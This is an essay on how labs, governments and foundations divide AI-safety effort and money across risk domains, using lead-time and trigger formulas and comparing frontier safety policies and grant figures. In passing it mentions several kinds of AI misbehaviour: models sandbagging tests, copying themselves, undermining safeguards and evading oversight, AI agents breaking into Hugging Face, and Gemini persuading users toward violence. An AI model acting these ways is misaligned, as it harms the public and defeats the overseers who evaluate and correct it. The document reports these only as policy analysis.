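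The admissions penalty for switching fields was about three-quarters smaller when one of an applicant's referees published in the new field, though this evidence is only suggestive. If the same is true of established researchers, a funder could make switching easier by keeping a few respected people in each domain to vouch for newcomers and guide them. This would cost less than maintaining a full research team in each domain.

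Newcomers' mistakes also waste more time in some domains than in others. Researchers can quickly find out that a new cyber test is broken by running it on a computer, but a badly designed year-long study of manipulation wastes the whole year, so it needs experienced people from the start.

### Where AI shortens lead time

AI systems can now write code for experiments, analyse results and search the literature, which helps a new team get started faster in an unfamiliar subject. They are less reliable at designing tests, as METR found when it graded AI-designed evaluations.

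Resolution has made the largest bet on this kind of help. It argues that better coding agents have made automated experiments feasible since late 2025, and that recent results in mathematics show models can contribute to theory. It wants to combine experiments and theory because a proof and an experiment can catch different mistakes. It also wants its researchers in one organisation so that they exchange ideas often. Separate groups that shared results every six months would exchange them only four times in two years.

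Resolution is not confident that automating research will work in time, even with AI systems that aren't deceptive. When Resolution launched, models still lacked the research judgement of the best people, and work that relies on judgement can contain errors that are very hard to spot. The organisation is too new to have shown whether its approach will work. If it does, alignment would benefit most, because so much alignment research happens on computers.

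Several of the slow steps in other domains do not depend on research speed:

- A clearance depends on investigators and officials, and governments decide how many of them to employ.
- A human trial lasts as long as the effect it measures, or as long as cells take to grow.
- Factories have to make vaccines and protective equipment, and regulators have to check them.
- Companies and agencies trust a team after they have seen how it handles secrets and mistakes.

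The effect on the whole lead time depends on how much of it AI can speed up. If AI makes a fraction f of the work k times as fast, a lead time T becomes

T × (1 − f + f/k)

In the chemical-weapons example, test-building takes 4 of the 17.5 months, so f is about 0.23. If AI makes that step ten times as fast, the total falls to 13.9 months, and even instant test-building would only reduce it to 13.5. For a cyber team with the same plan but no need for clearance, the tenfold speedup would cut the total from 9.5 months to 5.9.

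Faster AI research can also shorten the warning time. Suppose it cuts a capability's doubling time from eight months to four, so that three doublings take 12 months instead of 24. The cyber team would still be ready with six months to spare. The chemical-weapons team, which would have been more than six months early at the old rate, would now be about two months late, even with help from AI. Funders who expect AI to speed up research therefore have more reason to keep cleared specialists and laboratory teams in place, and can more safely leave computer-based work until they need it.

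## How laboratories, governments and funders divide their effort

Some expertise takes a few months to build and some takes years, so few institutions either put everything into the fastest-growing capability or divide their effort evenly. Most mix the two approaches. A complete mixed rule has three parts:

- full effort in any domain where a capability is close to a dangerous level;
- standing capacity in the other domains;
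- a reserve of money or staff, which a stated trigger releases when a stalled capability revives.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have published rules for testing and safeguards that resemble parts of a hedge against a change in trend, but none of the rules includes a reserve in case progress on a slowed capability picks up again. Coefficient Giving made part of its grant to Resolution conditional on hiring and computing needs, not on a change in AI capabilities.

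### Setting a trigger

A usable trigger needs a test that already exists, a score that counts as a warning, and someone who then has to release the money. It also has to go off early enough. If L is the lead time, I the interval between tests, A the time the funder takes to act and D the doubling time, the trigger should be below the dangerous level by a factor of

2^((L + I + A)/D)

Suppose it takes 12 months to build a team, evaluators test every six months, and the funder takes two months to decide. In the worst case, 20 months pass between the first sign and a working team. If the capability doubles every 8 months, the trigger for funding should be at about a sixth of the dangerous level. If it doubles every 4.7 months, the trigger should be at about a nineteenth, a level at which many alarms would be false. If a standing team had already done half the preparation, the delay would fall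 to 14 months, and even at the faster rate the trigger could be at about an eighth.

Google uses similar reasoning to set its alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress is so fast that the safety buffer is no longer adequate, Google may test more often or move the thresholds, so growth rates affect how early it is alerted. But when a model reaches an alert threshold, Google can also respond by updating the threshold, if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That may be the right decision, but unless Google explains its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether it corrected a badly set threshold or ignored a valid warning.

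Some domains have no usable trigger. OpenAI has not defined levels of risk for manipulation, and it says that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A funder who waits for a test result there may not act until harm has already occurred.

Tests can also be late or weak. In the October 2024 entry of its public log of safety policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that one round of tests was three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy required. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.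 That change is reasonable, but at 4.7 months per doubling, the three extra months mean that a trigger has to be about a third lower to give the same protection.

Even a careful test may be inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. OpenAI also defaults to caution, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. A funder could similarly release part of the reserve after an inconclusive result.

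A trigger that measures the pace of progress can go off too late. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists two signs that AI self-improvement has become critical: an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist, and several months in which OpenAI produces each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If confirming the speed-up took three months, OpenAI would by then have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace.

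Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a comparable trigger, a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automated research. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithms together normally improve ninefold in a year, so doubling the rate would mean two years of progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools merely keep progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

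A trigger also achieves nothing if nobody has agreed what to do next. OpenAI's framework calls for halting development at critical levels until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards would be. A company can also change its promises. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Since February 2026, its commitments to delay have depended on what competitors are doing. A funder can make its own promise harder to abandon by handing the reserve to another organisation with written terms for its release.

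### What the laboratories track

Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three below differ most on cyber, manipulation and nuclear weapons.

| Domain | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Critical level, plus a lower "tracked" level | Two thresholds |
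| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research only | Same levels as biology | Not listed |
| Cyberattack | Tracked | Critical level | Not listed |
| Manipulation | Removed in 2025 | Exploratory critical level | Not listed |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Two critical levels | Threshold |
| Misalignment and loss of control | Research only | "Tracked" level for stealth | Threshold |

OpenAI's version is the closest to the mixed rule. In its tracked categories, OpenAI tests every major release and prepares safeguards. Its research categories include a model's ability to copy itself and survive without help, to underperform deliberately in tests, and to undermine its own safeguards. In these, OpenAI studies how harm might happen and develops better tests, which is a form of standing capacity.

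OpenAI tracks a capability only if it meets five criteria. The capability must have a plausible route to harm, and the harm must be severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must also be able to measure the capability. Growth rate is not a criterion. The measurability requirement is a problem for anyone worried about revivals, since a capability may be hard to measure only because few people have tried. OpenAI's research categories partly solve this, because a capability in them can become a tracked one once good tests exist.

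Persuasion is in neither group because OpenAI decided that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI still prohibits the use of its products for political manipulation and investigates misuse, but it does so outside this framework.

In May 2026 OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework covers manipulation and loss of control as well as cyber and weapons, and sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory, and prefers monitoring products after release to testing models beforehand. Monitoring can catch a real influence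 campaign that a laboratory test would miss, but it gives little warning because the model is already in use when the evidence appears.

Google went further by giving manipulation its own critical level, although it also describes this as exploratory. It recommends the same basic security for models that reach this level as for those that reach its cyber and weapons levels. It does not think manipulation justifies more expensive protection, because the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself in other ways. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for models that are good at evading oversight and understanding their own situation, but not for manipulation.

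Anthropic's list is the narrowest, and it shows that such lists are a poor guide to effort. Its main policy concentrates on the most extreme catastrophes and has no cyber threshold, yet Anthropic runs the Mythos Preview vulnerability project. A separate compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic also named cyber as one of four risks that governments should regulate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

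None of the three companies chooses its categories by growth rate. OpenAI and Google mix full tracking with exploratory work, while Anthropic's main policy selects risks by severity. The frameworks show what each company has promised to examine but not how it divides its effort, because they omit the staff and computing power each category receives.

### Fixed categories in the European Union

Regulators can keep companies assessing a risk even when AI's scores in that domain look flat. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with its AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), signatories must always consider and develop scenarios for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also calls for open-ended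 testing to find unexpected behaviour, which could help with dangers nobody has listed.

The EU's code is a hedge, because its four categories stay the same however fast each capability grows. It has probably had some effect already, since OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework partly to comply with it. But the code requires companies only to give each category some attention, and sets no minimum for staff or money. A company can cover manipulation with a few scenarios and some monitoring while its cyber team grows tenfold.

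The EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the office and its American and British counterparts as small teams that need outside expertise to fulfil their basic mandates.

### The British allocation

The UK published unusually detailed figures on 24 October 2026. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the listed items to £621 million, of which four security programmes receive £415 million:

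| Programme | Allocation | Share of the £415 million |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | 40% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | 17% |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | 14% |

The other £206 million mostly supports industry, including a sovereign investment fund and a chip-design academy.

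Biology gets £165 million and the two cyber programmes £130 million, although cyber has the faster measured growth. The biology money includes £100 million for the AI Biosecurity Lab, and the rest pays for tracking dangerous pathogens and developing medical countermeasures. Counting the companies' promised help for the lab, worth up to £200 million, would raise biology's share of the security total to 59%. The split looks more like a hedge, or a judgement about which harm would be worst, than a decision to follow growth, and it also fits biology's long lead times.

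The figures support only a cautious conclusion, because the government did not present £621 million as a total and the items may cover different numbers of years. They also cover only new announcements, so they leave out existing spending on cyber defence. Manipulation and loss of control have no programme of their own. AISI works on both, but the plan does not say how AISI will divide its £120 million.

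The US order of June 2026 is closer to following the fastest-growing capability, because it directs agencies to test new models for cyber capabilities in particular. It is an instruction rather than a budget, so it does not show how the US government divides its money.

### Foundations and smaller funds

Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing quickly, but published totals seldom distinguish between risk domains. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that the field had received less than $5 billion in total by mid-2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient Giving's staff expect about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from Good Ventures, its main funder. That is about half of the $2 billion Coefficient is on course to give to all causes this year.

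Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), issued before the organisation became Coefficient, offered roughly $40 million for work in 21 areas, including attempts to make models misbehave, ways to read a model's internal workings, and theories of how models generalise from their training. Nearly all 21 areas concern misaligned AI, so the call spread money across methods within one risk domain, much as Krakovna recommended in 2017. Separate calls covered AI governance and better capability tests.

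The call also marked eight areas as favourites and set a high bar for three: more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. New designs and new approaches might matter most if the current training paradigm gave way to another. Coefficient may have had good reasons for caution, since such projects are hard to judge. Coefficient also said that the list was biased towards subjects its evaluators already knew, so the range of work a funder supports depends partly on whom it has hired.

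Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that AI safety has perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide. If they had to distribute $1 billion a year, each would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. A grantmaker who could investigate ten proposals a year would need them to average about $2 million to $3 million. A small standing team in a stalled domain might cost less than that and take just as long to assess, so staff shortages favour grants to large organisations. Coefficient has closed an open call so that its staff can look for neglected gaps themselves, but this takes more staff time per dollar granted.

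The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on global catastrophic risks, has become less diverse in the causes it funds. In 2025 it allocated about $34 million to 89 organisations. AI received roughly $29 million, or 86%, and biosecurity about $2.6 million, or 7.5%. Other catastrophic risks received less than 1%. These are estimates, because some organisations work on several causes. The fund used to give a larger share to reducing the risk of nuclear war and preparing for disasters of any kind, though the figures for earlier years are rougher. Its move towards AI looks like a case of following growth when choosing between causes. The available breakdown does not separate AI funding for cyber from funding for manipulation or loss of control.

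Founders Pledge came much closer to deliberate hedging in the first half of 2026. It made five grants worth about $1.16 million, with 60% of the money ($700,000) going to two groups that test AI for manipulation. It chose them partly because most laboratories did not formally track the risk and the EU would soon have to enforce rules on it. One recipient, FAR.AI, had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused direct requests. Google then built its own tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. So a small team can find a serious problem in a domain where the developer's own scores look flat.

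Open calls do not always spread funding across the subjects they cover. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists fund jointly, invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 grants totaling more than $5 million. Several concern biology, cyber or agents, but none has synthetic content or manipulation in its title. The fund may have received too few good proposals on those subjects, which is likely in any domain with few specialists.

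Some grantmakers reject both approaches. *My Grantmaking Strategy for Surviving Superintelligence* argues for focusing on unaligned superintelligence because it would almost certainly cause an existential catastrophe, while other AI problems are less likely to. A funder who accepts those estimates has little reason to consider growth rates or whether progress might revive in other domains.

There is some evidence that early, unfashionable grants can prove useful later. Coefficient helped to start Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and gave it another $36 million in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to analyse the incident. A funder who had waited for such an incident could not have created Redwood in time. But Coefficient's successes are easier to see than the early grants that achieved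 little.

### What researchers would fund

Researchers' priorities are broad. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security. Studies of how abilities emerge as models grow and tests for dangerous weapons and cyber capabilities both ranked near the top. These ratings support spending on early warning, which is useful whether funders follow the fastest-growing capability or hedge against a change in trend.

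The 2026 Singapore Consensus likewise combines urgent cyber work with preparatory experiments on retrained open models. Neither exercise is a budget. A specialist can rate ten areas as important without saying which should lose money to fund the others, and people may rate their own fields generously.

### Safety money that depends on AI companies

The trend in funding could also reverse. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, discussed the expected wealth in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger said that if donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give around $40 billion a year, four to five times as much as the Gates Foundation.

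That figure covers every cause, from global health to the arts, and AI safety would get only part of it. It also depended on listings that had not yet happened when Berger spoke in September 2026. Even so, 80,000 Hours thinks AI safety could eventually receive as much each year as it had received in its whole history. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* warns that money will arrive faster than anyone can absorb it.

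Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that if independent scrutiny of AI companies depends on donors whose wealth is in those companies, a fall in share prices would weaken that scrutiny. Those donors would also lose money if the scrutiny lowered the companies' value, which could discourage them from paying for it.

The money is already concentrated. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025 (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). Cari Tuna, who founded it with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS (2026) that other donors gave over $200 million of this, so the couple probably supplied around four-fifths. New donors would make Coefficient less dependent on one family, but if most of them worked at Anthropic, their wealth would rise and fall together.

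A slump in AI share prices would probably cut funding most for safety work on stalled capabilities. Suppose a foundation has $10 billion in AI shares, spends 10% of that a year, and has promised $350 million a year to large organisations. It has $650 million a year left for everything else. If the shares lose 60% of their value, its annual budget falls to $400 million, and only $50 million is left. The small teams that work on stalled capabilities would have to compete for that money with every other project that hasn't been promised funding.

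One argument for still holding AI shares is that their value tends to rise when AI advances quickly, so a safety funder may have the most money when the danger is growing fastest. If AI shares slumped because AI had stopped improving, the need for safety work might fall too. But AI companies can also lose value because of price competition, a court ruling or higher interest rates while their models keep improving. A serious accident could lower share prices and make safety work more urgent at the same time.

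A funder can keep most of the benefit of AI shares and protect its standing teams by funding the teams several years ahead or by holding their funding in cash and bonds. Five teams of eight people, at an assumed $300,000 a person, would cost $12 million a year, or $36 million over three years. That is less than a quarter of Coefficient's grant to Resolution.
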